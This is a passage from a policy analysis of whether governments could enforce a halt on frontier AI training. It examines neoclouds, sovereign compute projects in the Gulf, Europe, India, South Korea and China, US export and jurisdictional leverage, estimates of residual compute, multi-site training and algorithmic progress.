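On its August call, Nvidia named neoclouds it supplies in Armenia, Taiwan, India, Australia and Malaysia, and one that operates across Africa. Several serve state-backed customers. American officials could put pressure on them through export licences and Nvidia's deliveries, but would need the local government's help to stop a training run within days. Even if every government were willing, the requests would go through different ministries and courts, which would make it hard to halt all providers at the same hour.

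Most of these companies probably don't have a cluster large enough for a frontier run today. They would matter more for a ban covering every customer than for a halt on five named developers.

Neoclouds also get the newest hardware as soon as the hyperscalers do, so a developer that switched to a neocloud would not have to accept older chips. Nvidia's November announcement, reprinted in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026), lists CoreWeave and Nebius alongside Google, Microsoft and Oracle as companies already running Vera Rubin racks.

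Records of who uses the chips are likely to be weaker too, though direct evidence on neoclouds' record-keeping is scarce. In the arrangement Reuters described, CoreWeave rented capacity on its machines to Google, which supplied it to OpenAI. CoreWeave could know how much capacity Google had rented without knowing what OpenAI was doing with it. If a fourth company owned the building, an official would need records from all four to trace a training run to a particular rack. Small providers also lack the hyperscalers' compliance departments.

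Some neoclouds are moving toward software and services that should give them better logs, which would help governments. CoreWeave reported that 70% of its new cloud customers in the third quarter used Forge, part of its own software, and Nebius sells a service that runs models on its customers' behalf. However, frontier developers are the customers most likely to bring their own software.

Expiring contracts are a further weakness. More than 130,000 of CoreWeave's chips come off contract in 2027. CoreWeave expects to rent them out again, and in a tight market it probably will, but each expiry gives a displaced developer a chance to bid for the chips. Officials who keep a register of clusters should therefore record when each contract ends.

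### What financial strain would do to the number of firms

The neoclouds' debts have made investors nervous. The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose* asks how many of these young companies the market and Nvidia can support. GlobalData's analyst, quoted by Gibson, warns that a backlog isn't cash, because neoclouds must borrow tens of billions of dollars to deliver what they have sold. GlobalData expects companies without strong backing to merge or find a buyer. According to Radar Digital, Nscale's prospectus shows a large gap between its signed contracts and its working infrastructure.

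Nvidia is also becoming choosier. Kress said in November that the company would be "disciplined & selective" in its support, and Tunguz reports that she wants neoclouds to bring their own capital and buildings with power already connected. That favours companies that are already large.

But demand is strong. Nebius's prices per chip-hour rose by more than 20% between the second and third quarters, and Nvidia said in August that its chips were fully used at every cloud it supplied. Nebius had $16.1 billion of debt against $12.3 billion of equity, which is much safer than CoreWeave's position, but delays at another company's data centre in New Jersey pushed some of Nebius's revenue into 2027. The strain therefore comes from the cost and timing of finance, and rising chip rental prices will keep some companies that look weak today in business.

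Consolidation still seems likely among the smaller providers, and GlobalData sees the planned share sales by Nscale and Lambda as the test. If investors buy the shares, other neoclouds will find it easier to raise money and stay independent; otherwise, mergers should speed up. But a merger can fail even when it makes business sense. In October 2025, shareholders of Core Scientific, which leases data centres to CoreWeave, rejected CoreWeave's takeover offer.

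Consolidation would only slightly change the number of chip owners a government would need to involve to halt the five leading developers. Seven supply those developers now, and there will be nine if Nscale and Lambda deliver. A merger between CoreWeave and Lambda would then reduce the number to eight. Mergers among dozens of small neoclouds would not change it, but they would shorten the much longer list of companies that a ban on all frontier training would have to cover.

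Who buys a struggling neocloud matters more to the government's leverage than how many neoclouds remain. If Microsoft bought one, an order to Microsoft would also cover the neocloud's chips. If another neocloud bought it, officials would have fewer companies to contact, but the combined company might build larger clusters, which would be more useful to a developer cut off from the large clouds. If OpenAI bought it, the government would lose an outside company that could cut off OpenAI's computing power. If lenders seized the chips and sold them in small lots, the number of owners would rise, and some of the chips could leave the country unless export controls stopped them.

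Bankruptcy wouldn't cancel a halt order. US law pauses most creditors' claims against a bankrupt company, but it generally lets the government keep using its regulatory powers. But the engineers who know how to shut down a cluster may have left by then, so the order should name someone at each site who has the authority and passwords to carry it out.

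## Do sovereign AI projects put compute beyond reach?

States build or sponsor sovereign AI projects to depend less on foreign compute providers, which are usually American. A country that no longer depended on them could ignore an American halt, but few are close to that. Most of the projects under way in late 2026 use American chips, and many have American operators or customers. China is the main exception.

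### Three tests of sovereignty

"Compute sovereignty" can mean at least three things: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, which country's companies own the data centres, and which country's companies supply the chips. *AI Compute Sovereignty*, by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, treats these separately and examines nine American, Chinese and European public cloud companies that together have about 70% of the world market.

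ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* summarises the results. The nine companies had 225 cloud regions, or clusters of linked data centres, and 132 of these had AI chips. These 132 were in 33 countries, which therefore pass the territorial test. Nine of those countries had chips suitable only for inference, leaving 24 where a customer could train a model. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries pass the ownership test, which requires a domestic company to run data centres at home.

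Most of the chips came from Nvidia, so few countries pass the chip test. Only the United States and China have companies that design AI chips for their own clouds on a large scale. Both fail if the test includes manufacturing, because TSMC makes most advanced American chips in Taiwan and Chinese chip factories still depend on foreign equipment.

These counts leave out smaller local clouds and clusters that states or developers own. They also don't measure size, so a country with a few hundred training chips counts the same as one with a million.

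Each kind of independence removes a different American power. If the chips are abroad, US officials can't send inspectors or cut the electricity. If a foreign company operates the chips, US officials can't simply order it to close an account. If the chips contain no American technology, US officials can't block further deliveries. A country that only hosts data centres gains the least independence, though its government can enter them even when the operator is American.

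### Who operates the data centres outside the United States?

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) collected public information, up to the third quarter of 2024, on 775 existing and planned data-centre projects in 123 countries. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but those projects accounted for 48% of total investment. Among projects with a stated AI use, those operated by American companies accounted for 56% of investment, those operated by domestic companies for 19%, and those operated by Chinese companies for almost none.

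The researchers used this to estimate how much of the world's computing capacity the US government could claim authority over. About 54% of capacity was in the United States. Adding 48% of the remaining 46% gives a total of 76%. Using the AI figure in place of 48% gives 80%.

The 54% covers data centres of every kind, but AI chips are more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of AI compute is in the United States and about 10% is in China, which leaves 18% elsewhere. If American companies operate 56% of that 18%, US authority could extend to about 82% of the world's AI compute. Only about 8% would be outside both countries and have no known American operator.

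This figure is rough because many of the projects existed only on paper and a quarter of the AI investment had no identified operator. Authority over a company also doesn't guarantee control over its machines. Richardson and colleagues expect that the United States would have to negotiate its claims with the host governments. They found more than $10 billion of projects with no known American or Chinese operator in countries such as India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa.

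### What governments are building

The table compares five national or regional efforts. The Indian and South Korean figures come from government and company announcements in 2025 and early 2026.

| Place | Planned | Running in late 2026 | Owners and operators | Whose law binds the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 5 GW, including the 1 GW Stargate UAE | First 200 MW due by the end of the year | G42 builds; OpenAI and Oracle are to operate Stargate UAE | Emirati and American |
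| Saudi Arabia | 1.9 GW by 2030, over 6 GW by 2034 | 467 MW of data centres of all kinds in early 2026 | Humain, with partners | Saudi; American for US partners |
| EU gigafactories | Up to seven sites, at least 600,000 chips in all | None | Private consortia | EU; American for any US members |
| India | A state scheme with more than 38,000 chips | Much of it available to rent | Mainly Indian cloud companies | Indian |
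| South Korea | 260,000 Nvidia chips | Part of it; the state bought about 13,000 chips in 2025 | The state, Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver | South Korean |

The Emirati project is the largest and the most closely tied to the United States. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes an agreement between the two governments under which G42, the Emirati AI company, leads a consortium with American partners. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the Emirates' national security adviser, controls G42. In return for Nvidia chips, the Emirates agreed to cut AI ties with China and invest in American data centres, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

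It is less clear who will own the chips at Stargate UAE, but the planned operators, OpenAI and Oracle, are both American. An order to them could therefore stop a training run there. The Emirati government could try to keep the machines running with its own engineers, but it would risk receiving no more chips.

Stargate UAE is still small. In mid-November, IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026) still described the first 200 megawatts, about a tenth of the capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025, as due this year. Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates in March, and The Straits Times reports that officials now expect to spread most of the campus's planned 5 gigawatts across the country, with some of it underground or inside mountains. Such sites would be harder for outsiders to monitor, but scattering them would also make them less suitable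 for a single large training run.

Saudi Arabia's state-owned Public Investment Fund set up Humain in May 2025 to build data centres and develop AI. The company has targets for 2030 and 2034 (Hancock, *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion*, 2026). Construction is at an early stage, with work begun on the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5-gigawatt campus on the Red Sea (MEED, *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work*, 2026).

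EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) reports that the Saudi company's newest deal with Nvidia would add as much as 84 megawatts, or about 27,000 chips, with the first due in the last quarter of 2026. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 of those megawatts are for an unnamed American customer. The US government could order that customer, which would use about 60% of the new capacity, to stop training even if Humain refused to disconnect it.

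### Europe is buying time on machines that don't exist yet

The European Commission opened bidding for its AI gigafactories on 30 July 2026. It plans four sites with at least 75,000 AI chips each and three with at least 100,000, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). Stan's *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (2026) reports that each would be about four times as powerful as the largest data centre now running in the EU. The plan is modest by American standards, since all seven sites together would have at least 600,000 chips and SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis alone already has about 550,000.

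The Commission speaks of €30 billion, about €10 billion of it public. The EU has committed only €1 billion, which member states must at least match. Another €4 billion depends on the EU's next long-term budget. Private consortia will pay for the sites and run them, and public bodies promise to buy computing time once the machines work. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the EU's purchases can't exceed 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment.

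Each site therefore needs other customers, and the tender suggests American hyperscalers as early customers. The hyperscalers could keep control of the capacity they rent, and their services might be exempt from the site's sovereignty conditions. Creatives Unite's *EU opens bidding for up to seven AI Gigafactories* adds that foreign cloud companies can also join a consortium if they meet conditions on EU control, security and jurisdiction, and that nobody has to switch to European processors later. The chips will mostly be American. According to *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*, the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure supplies.

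The gigafactories won't affect a halt soon. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) extends the original 12 November deadline for bids and now lists 3 December and 4 February 2027. Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* says that winners must start operating within 18 months of signing. If they sign in mid-2027, the last sites could open around the end of 2028. Until then, Europe has 19 smaller "AI factories" attached to its supercomputers.

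### India and South Korea

India and South Korea are building less than the Gulf states have announced, but their domestic companies have more control. India's government subsidises researchers and start-ups that rent chips from approved providers, most of them Indian. The 38,000 chips in the scheme belong to several companies at different sites, so they are much less useful for frontier training than a single cluster of that size. American companies are building on a larger scale in India. Google alone announced a $15 billion data-centre project in Andhra Pradesh in October 2025.

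South Korea is a better test of how sovereign compute could affect a halt. Its planned 260,000 Nvidia chips are for the government and four Korean companies, and Korean staff can run them without an American cloud. An American order to hyperscalers wouldn't affect these machines. Washington could threaten to withhold future chips or ask Seoul for help, and Seoul might agree if it shared Washington's fears about the next models. Seoul could then act easily because it would have only a few domestic companies to contact.

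In the Gulf, too, the Emirati government could very easily enforce a halt it supported, because one of its most senior officials controls the company. State sponsorship puts a cluster beyond the reach of foreign governments but usually makes it easier for the sponsoring government to control.

American companies also sell sovereignty as a product. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* surveys packages from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI. These can give a government more control over where its data is stored and how a model runs, but they often change the form of its dependence without ending it. For example, a ministry that buys a "sovereign" cloud operated by Microsoft moves its files home, but the operator must still obey American law.

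### What US powers still work once the chips are installed?

Export licences are the strongest power the United States has before chips are delivered. They cover Nvidia chips made in Taiwan as well as goods shipped from the United States, because US rules also apply to many foreign products made with American technology. Richardson and colleagues found that every AI project whose chips they could identify used American designs. Refusing a licence would therefore stop or delay nearly any large project outside China.

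A licence is much less useful after the chips are delivered, because they keep working even if the government revokes it. Withholding later deliveries and repairs takes months to have an effect, as it does with neoclouds. Officials planning a halt should therefore attach conditions while the buyer is still waiting for chips. A US scheme created in 2024 already lets approved foreign data centres import chips without individual licences if they accept reporting duties and inspections. A similar condition could require buyers to suspend frontier training on request, though the published terms of the Gulf deals don't seem to include one.

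Washington has given up some of this power in the Emirates. Hancock reports that the United States upgraded the country's export status in 2026, which lets G42 buy advanced chips without a licence until 2027. After that, G42 loses this access unless it changes its structure. The deadline preserves more American leverage than a permanent permission would, but any chips G42 installs before then will remain in place.

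Duties on American companies and citizens are more useful for a fast halt, because they apply to machines already in use. Under international law, a state can claim authority over its nationals, including companies, when they act abroad. The United States used this power on 7 October 2022, when it restricted Americans from supporting advanced chip production in China. Within days, American suppliers were withdrawing engineers from the memory-chip maker YMTC. The factory kept running without them. Losing its operator would disrupt a data centre more, because the operator controls the accounts and management software.

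To reach foreign subsidiaries, a US law authorising a halt would have to cover foreign companies that Americans own or control, as US sanctions on Iran have since 2012. The host country might forbid the subsidiary to obey. A 1996 EU law, for example, forbids companies based there to comply with certain American sanctions. But when the United States restored its Iran sanctions in 2018, large European companies such as the oil producer Total left Iran because access to American banks and customers was worth more to them. Oracle and Microsoft depend on the United States even more than those companies did.

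None of these duties would stop a domestic company from training its own model on chips it already has. If Humain did this with Saudi staff, American officials could threaten to block future chip deliveries and order American partners to leave, but they would need the Saudi government to switch off the machines.

European law may gradually shrink the role of American cloud operators. Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying* describes the EU's planned Cloud and AI Development Act, which has four levels of sovereignty and would restrict foreign cloud companies' handling of sensitive work. But such rules would mostly affect public services and critical infrastructure, and frontier training doesn't necessarily fall into either category.

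### China has its own chips and clouds

China is the only country outside the United States with large domestic cloud companies and a large domestic supply of AI chips. Its companies legally owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Including Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips, their total was about 1.7 million H100 equivalents, roughly what OpenAI alone was using. That could support serious training if a few developers controlled most of it.

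An American order to hyperscalers would barely affect compute in China. Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent and ByteDance run their own clouds there, and Chinese law requires even the Microsoft and Amazon clouds in mainland China to have Chinese operators. Export controls can slow the growth of Chinese compute, but they can't stop a training run on chips that Alibaba already owns.

The exception is compute that Chinese developers rent abroad, which Epoch AI's 5% leaves out. If ByteDance trains on Oracle's machines in Malaysia, the United States can order Oracle to cut it off, and the Commerce Department's November rule on remote access suggests that it wants to. If ByteDance rents Nvidia chips from a Malaysian company instead, the United States would need Malaysia's cooperation or a credible threat to that company's future chip supply. A strict American policy would therefore push Chinese customers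 towards non-American cloud companies, and some towards domestic machines.

A halt that bound only American developers would give Chinese developers time to catch up. American companies would certainly raise this objection, and it would become stronger the longer the halt lasted. A lasting halt therefore requires China to stop training too.

Beijing could probably halt frontier training through its cloud companies, because it also has only a few large companies to contact, and courts constrain its power over them less. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that China's internet regulator had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and buying one of Nvidia's chips. The state also owns the three big telecoms companies, which run their own clouds.

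China's 2021 ban on Bitcoin mining shows the reach and limits of this power. Mining uses large numbers of specialised computers. In June, officials in Sichuan told power companies to cut off the mines they had identified. Researchers at Cambridge estimated that China's share of world mining fell from nearly half in April to zero in July. By September the estimate was back above a fifth, apparently because miners were operating in secret. Frontier training would be harder to hide, because mining can be split among many small sites.

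China's big cloud companies, though, resemble Google more than CoreWeave because they are also AI developers. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance train leading models on their own machines, so the Chinese government would be relying on the developers to stop themselves. Foreign governments would also have to trust the Chinese government's account of the halt, unless an agreement let them inspect the data centers. The obstacles to a Chinese halt are therefore more likely to be a lack of political will and the difficulty of verification than a lack of government power over Chinese companies.

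### Did the June directive push governments away?

People who oppose using this leverage argue that each use encourages other countries to escape it. The US action against Anthropic's models on 12 June 2026 looks like a good test, since it cut off foreign users' access to Fable and Mythos without warning. Five days later, *US AI export crackdown on Anthropic sparks global push for sovereign AI* (Hsiao, 2026) reported such a reaction. *The Sovereignty Paradox*, by the consultancy Axon Partners Group, used the shutdown to introduce its advice to Middle Eastern governments on which parts of the AI supply chain to own and which to buy from several partners.

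The directive didn't cause the EU's gigafactory plan, though it may have helped win support for it. The Commission had already announced the policy in April 2025, the EU had adopted the legal framework at the start of 2026, and the €1 billion comes from the 2021–2027 budget. The EU opened the tender seven weeks after the directive, and *EU aims to build AI gigafactories of its own* (Shelton, 2026) describes the tender as an attempt to gain independence from non-European governments.

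Saudi spending has a similar history. On 8 November the kingdom's National Infrastructure Fund agreed to lend Humain up to $667 million in two loans. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), $293 million is for chips needing about 25 megawatts, and the rest is for grid connections that could eventually serve 1 gigawatt. Both loans carry out part of a framework that the two sides signed in January, five months before the directive.

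The sums are also small compared with the plans. Nvidia puts the cost of its newest equipment at $40 billion per gigawatt, so filling the 1.9 gigawatts planned for 2030 would cost about $76 billion, or about 260 times the chip loan. The Public Investment Fund is telling its companies to rely less on state money, so Humain is looking for outside investors.

That search is bringing the Gulf companies closer to the United States. Hancock reports that G42 has held early talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. Mohammed Soliman of the advisory firm McLarty Associates told her that both G42 and Humain want outside capital partly to keep their access to American technology. The talks became public in September, almost three months after the directive. The Emirates would be unlikely to consider selling control of its national AI company to Americans if the directive had frightened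 it into seeking independence.

There is plenty of talk about the directive but little sign that it has led governments to spend more. But less than six months have passed, and a large data centre takes longer than that to plan, so the lack of extra spending is weak evidence that no reaction is coming.

The directive also concerned models, and more chips would not have restored access to Fable. A government worried about losing access to a model can keep a freely downloadable one running on its own machines. This requires compute for inference, which does little to undermine a training halt. The government would need a frontier-scale cluster only if it wanted to train its own rival to Fable.

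The longer history of chip controls gives the argument more support. Four months before the directive, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* that export controls had already encouraged countries to build domestic capabilities. They concluded that almost no country can become independent at every stage, from minerals to applications, and recommended alliances and a wider choice of suppliers. Their publisher, the Brookings Institution, receives money from Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TSMC, which would all lose business if countries became self-sufficient, but countries do depend on a few chip companies.

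China is the clearest case of a government losing leverage by using it. After the United States tightened controls on Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025, official Nvidia sales to China paused, and Huawei became the country's largest source of AI computing power, at least by rated speed. Yet Epoch AI also finds that China's share of the world's compute has fallen. The controls held China back, but they also made it less dependent on American chips, so the United States lost influence over it.

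Few other countries could follow China, which had a huge home market and an established chip industry. Most would have to replace American operators first and keep buying American chips for many years. How quickly they tried to become independent would depend on the kind of halt. The June directive was aimed at foreigners. Anthropic had to switch the models off for everyone, but US organisations were the first to get Mythos back. Putting foreigners last is the treatment most likely to make an ally want its own models. Allies would have less reason to leave if a halt stopped American developers' training but kept existing services open to everyone. A European government that responded to a halt by building a gigafactory would probably wait two years or more for the site to open, and it would still need to buy chips from a supplier such as Nvidia.

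## How much compute outside the large clouds would keep a frontier run going?

If the hyperscalers obeyed a halt, most of the AI compute still usable (the residual compute) would be in neoclouds, sovereign AI projects and company-owned clusters. In theory, it is enough for dozens of frontier training runs. But a displaced American developer could probably gather enough for only a couple, and very few sites outside the hyperscalers could host a run alone. The compute needed to train a model of a given ability also falls every year, so a halt that works well for a month could be much less effective after two years.

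### From a share to a number of runs

The hyperscalers' share of the world's compute is a poor guide to whether a halt would work. Their share rose from 63% to 71% in less than two years, but the compute outside their control also grew, because the world's stock tripled in 2025 alone, by Epoch AI's estimate. At the end of 2025, the remaining 29% of roughly 20 million H100 equivalents came to 5.8 million, nearly as much as the whole world had a year earlier.

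The number of chips a training run needs is *C*/(*T* × *p* × *u*), where *C* is the number of operations, *T* the length of the run in seconds, *p* the chip's peak speed in operations a second and *u* the fraction of that peak the run achieves. A run of 10²⁷ operations over 90 days (7.8 million seconds), on H100s that reach 40% of their 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations a second, would need about 325,000 chips. At that rate, 5.8 million H100e would be enough for about 18 such runs.

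Each of these inputs could be different, which would change the number of chips needed. A developer that trains in 8-bit arithmetic, which runs twice as fast on an H100, might need about half as many. Reinforcement learning usually needs more chips, because those that generate attempts spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* assumed that training runs could last two to nine months. Over nine months, the same run would need only 108,000 chips.

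The answer depends most on the size of the run, which developers rarely publish. The largest run with a public estimate is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra was the company's biggest run yet and used more than 100,000 chips at the Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026) reports that they were Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips and that there are plans to bring 400,000 chips online for what comes next. One Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100e, so Astra used at least 250,000 H100e. Over 90 days at 40% of peak, they would perform about 8 × 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI hasn't said how long the run lasted, but two to nine months would give between 5 × 10²⁶ and 2.3 × 10²⁷ operations.

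Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If the largest runs had kept to that pace since Grok 4 came out in July 2025, they would now take about 5 × 10²⁷ operations. Astra probably used much less, so the trend figure is best treated as a high estimate for today.

The supply figure also needs updating. In September, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated that the sites it tracks covered 44% of the world's AI compute. Globaia (2026), which republishes the site data, puts the total for those sites at 13.9 million H100e early that month, which implies about 32 million H100e in operation worldwide. If the hyperscalers still held 71% of the world total, about 9.2 million H100e were outside their control.

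| Run | Operations | H100e needed for 90 days | Runs that fit in 5.8 million (end of 2025) | Runs that fit in 9.2 million (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 163,000 | 36 | 57 |
| GPT-6 Astra, if it took 90 days | about 8 × 10²⁶ | 250,000 | 23 | 37 |
| Worked example | 10²⁷ | 325,000 | 18 | 28 |
| A run on 400,000 Blackwell chips | about 3 × 10²⁷ | 1 million | 6 | 9 |
| Fivefold yearly trend since Grok 4 | about 5 × 10²⁷ | 1.6 million | 4 | 6 |

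As long as developers keep scaling up, a halt becomes easier to enforce each year. Frontier runs grow fivefold a year and the world's compute grows by a factor of 2.6, so the number of frontier runs that fit in a constant share of that compute falls by almost half each year. A halt reverses this trend because it freezes the size of the largest lawful run while factories keep delivering chips, including to owners the order doesn't reach.

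### What a displaced developer could actually use

Some of the 5.8 million H100e weren't running at the end of 2025. If installation took one to two quarters, only 60% to 80% of the chips sold by then were in operation, or 3.5 to 4.6 million H100e. The September figure of 9.2 million counts only working sites, so it needs no such deduction.

Chinese companies own about 5% of the world's compute. If that share hasn't changed, they own 1.6 million of the 9.2 million chips outside the large clouds. An American developer evading a halt would be unlikely to get access to these chips, so it could draw on about 7.6 million whether or not China joined the halt. If China did join, Chinese developers would lose the use of the 1.6 million too.

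Most of the remaining chips already have customers. CoreWeave had a backlog of about $104 billion at the end of June, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave reports $2.58 billion Q2 2026 revenue amid infrastructure expansion* (2026). That equals about ten years of revenue at that quarter's rate. Much of the backlog is for sites that CoreWeave has yet to build, but it still shows how little capacity is waiting for a new tenant. Existing contracts wouldn't always keep a halted developer out, though, because some of CoreWeave's chips are committed to OpenAI, which could try to move a run onto them without outbidding anyone. An official who subtracts all committed chips from the total would therefore miss some of the chips a halted developer could reach fastest.

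Many chips are also spread across too many sites. CoreWeave's *A Defining Year for The Essential Cloud for AI* reports that the company had 43 active data centres in 2025. CoreWeave's 850,000 H100e would average about 20,000 per site, so the example run would fill 16 average sites. A developer would probably leave out the oldest chips, because in conventional training every chip waits for the slowest. That would remove less compute than the number of chips suggests, since the H100e unit already counts slower chips as less.

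Nobody has measured how much of the pool one developer could assemble. In its 2024 study of scaling, Epoch AI assumed that a single company could obtain 10% to 40% of the available supply for training spread over several places. The same share of 7.6 million H100e would be 0.8 to 3 million, enough for two to nine runs of 10²⁷ operations, or between half a run and nearly two at the trend size. Epoch AI was considering a company that buys openly with its investors' support. A developer under a halt order would have to find owners willing to break the law with it, so the low end is the better estimate, and even that may be too high.

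### How many sites could hold a run alone?

In late November, four of the five largest AI data centres belonged to Oracle, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, according to Epoch AI. The largest, Colossus 2, belonged to SpaceX and had 1.475 million H100e. It could handle four of the example runs at once, or complete one run of the trend size in about 99 days.

The table lists large sites whose chips belong to someone other than a hyperscaler, or to an owner that Epoch AI hasn't identified. The late-2026 figures are mostly projections from June, except those for the two Colossus sites and Cedar Rapids. Epoch AI expected the Cedar Rapids site, which belongs to the data-centre developer QTS, to have 990,000 H100e by mid-November. But the site wasn't among the five largest later that month, so it probably had less than the fifth-largest site's 769,000.

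| Site | Owner of the chips | Known users | H100e in late 2026 | Projected later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceX | SpaceX, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,475,000 | not available |
| Cedar Rapids, Iowa (QTS) | not identified | not identified | probably under 769,000 | 3.5 million in November 2027 |
| Nusajaya, Malaysia | not identified | not identified | 490,000 | not available |
| Colossus 1, Memphis | SpaceX | Anthropic | 280,000 | not available |
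| Lake Mariner, New York | Fluidstack | Anthropic, G42 | 270,000 | 470,000 in March 2027 |
| Denton, Texas | CoreWeave | not identified | 250,000 | not available |
| Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | G42 | OpenAI | 250,000 | 2 million in January 2028 |
| Helios, Texas | CoreWeave | Microsoft | 160,000 | 480,000 in January 2028 |
| Sines, Portugal | Nscale | Microsoft | 32,000 | 470,000 in September 2027 |

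Colossus 2 has far more than 325,000 H100e today, Nusajaya probably has enough, and Cedar Rapids may. Four more sites have 250,000 to 280,000, enough to complete the example run in 104 to 117 days instead of 90, so 325,000 is not a strict cut-off. The estimates are also uncertain. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* reports that its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. It also notes that a site may run many jobs or serve several tenants, so its full capacity might not be available for one run.

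Seven sites outside the hyperscalers could finish the example run within four months, but that list would shrink quickly if a government extended its order to other companies. At the end of 2025, SpaceX's AI division and CoreWeave together held 1.4 million of the 5.8 million H100e outside the hyperscalers, or about a quarter. Adding them to the order would remove three of the seven sites, if Cedar Rapids is one of theirs. Adding Fluidstack would remove a fourth site. An American order could reach Cedar Rapids whoever owns the chips. Stargate UAE is abroad, but two American companies, OpenAI and Oracle, are due to operate it. Nusajaya is the only one of the seven that is abroad and has no known American company in charge.

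Epoch AI may have missed some large sites. Its public list had grown to 99 sites by late November, but it generally includes only those planned to reach about 100 megawatts. With current Nvidia chips, 100 megawatts can power a little under 120,000 H100e, about a third of what the example run needs. Most of the missing sites are therefore probably too small for a frontier run alone, though several together could support one.

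### Training across several sites

In conventional training, groups of chips combine their corrections to the model after every step. This is easy inside one building but difficult between cities, because the chips have to exchange an enormous amount of data.

Developers can train a model across several sites in two ways. A company that owns the sites can lay very fast private links between them and train almost as if they were one cluster. Google has said it trained Gemini 2.5 Pro across several data centres, and OpenAI has said the same of GPT-4.5. Alternatively, each site can train its own copy of the model and merge it with the others at intervals. Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method, published in 2023, merged the copies about every 500 steps, which cut the traffic between sites about 500-fold with little loss of quality in small experiments. Reinforcement learning is even easier to divide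 between sites, because the chips that generate attempts need to receive the updated model but don't have to exchange corrections with each other.

Developers have a commercial reason to do more training of this kind. Epoch AI estimates that longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, but developers can't keep lengthening runs forever. They could respond by spreading training over more clusters.

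Openly documented training runs over the ordinary internet are much smaller. The start-up Prime Intellect finished training INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, in late 2024. The run used up to 112 H100s on three continents and took about 6 × 10²² operations. Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters that the Templar project published in early 2026, took about 5 × 10²³ operations. That is eight times as many, but still about 1/2,000 of the example run's total.

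A company can train a frontier model across several sites if it controls the sites and the links between them. Nobody has publicly shown that a developer could do it on machines rented from a dozen unrelated owners. Training that way would probably take much longer and waste a lot of compute at first, but a regulator shouldn't count on that lasting, since lawful developers are working to reduce both problems.

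A regulator should therefore watch sites well below the size of a full run. Suppose it registers every site with at least a tenth of the compute the example run needs, or 32,500 H100e. CoreWeave's site at Dalton, Georgia, is about that size, with 12,750 chips and 28 megawatts of power, according to Globaia. If the residual compute is 9.2 million H100e, there can't be more than 283 such sites outside the hyperscalers. The real number must be much lower, because Colossus 2 accounts for a large part of the total and many chips sit in smaller rooms. An inspectorate could manage even 283 sites, though many are abroad. Most would be too small for a public list like Epoch AI's, so officials would need sales records from chip makers and server assemblers to find them all.

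### How fast the compute requirement falls

Researchers keep finding better algorithms and training data, so a later model can match an earlier one with less training compute. This is usually called algorithmic progress, and estimates of its speed differ enormously.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, a review revised in February 2026, lists three of the lower estimates of how fast algorithms improve. An older estimate from Epoch AI is that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in 2025 that the yearly factor was about 4. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) estimated about 3 from the falling price of running open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

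More recent estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, also from February 2026, concludes that the requirement falls severalfold each year, possibly by a factor of ten or more. MIRI, a research institute that favours an international halt, measured how quickly the minimum training compute used to reach each level of ability fell, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. A weighted average over the levels gives a factor of 60 a year, and the median is about 16. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the essay considered 60 too high but 3 too low.

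The estimates disagree partly because MIRI's method includes the compute saved by distillation, or training on a better model's answers, while estimates based on pretraining alone leave it out. Distillation lets a developer catch up with much less compute than getting there first takes, so the high rates are relevant to someone who wants to reproduce the best model that existed when the halt began. A developer trying to go beyond that model has no better one to learn from, and would probably progress at closer to the lower rates.

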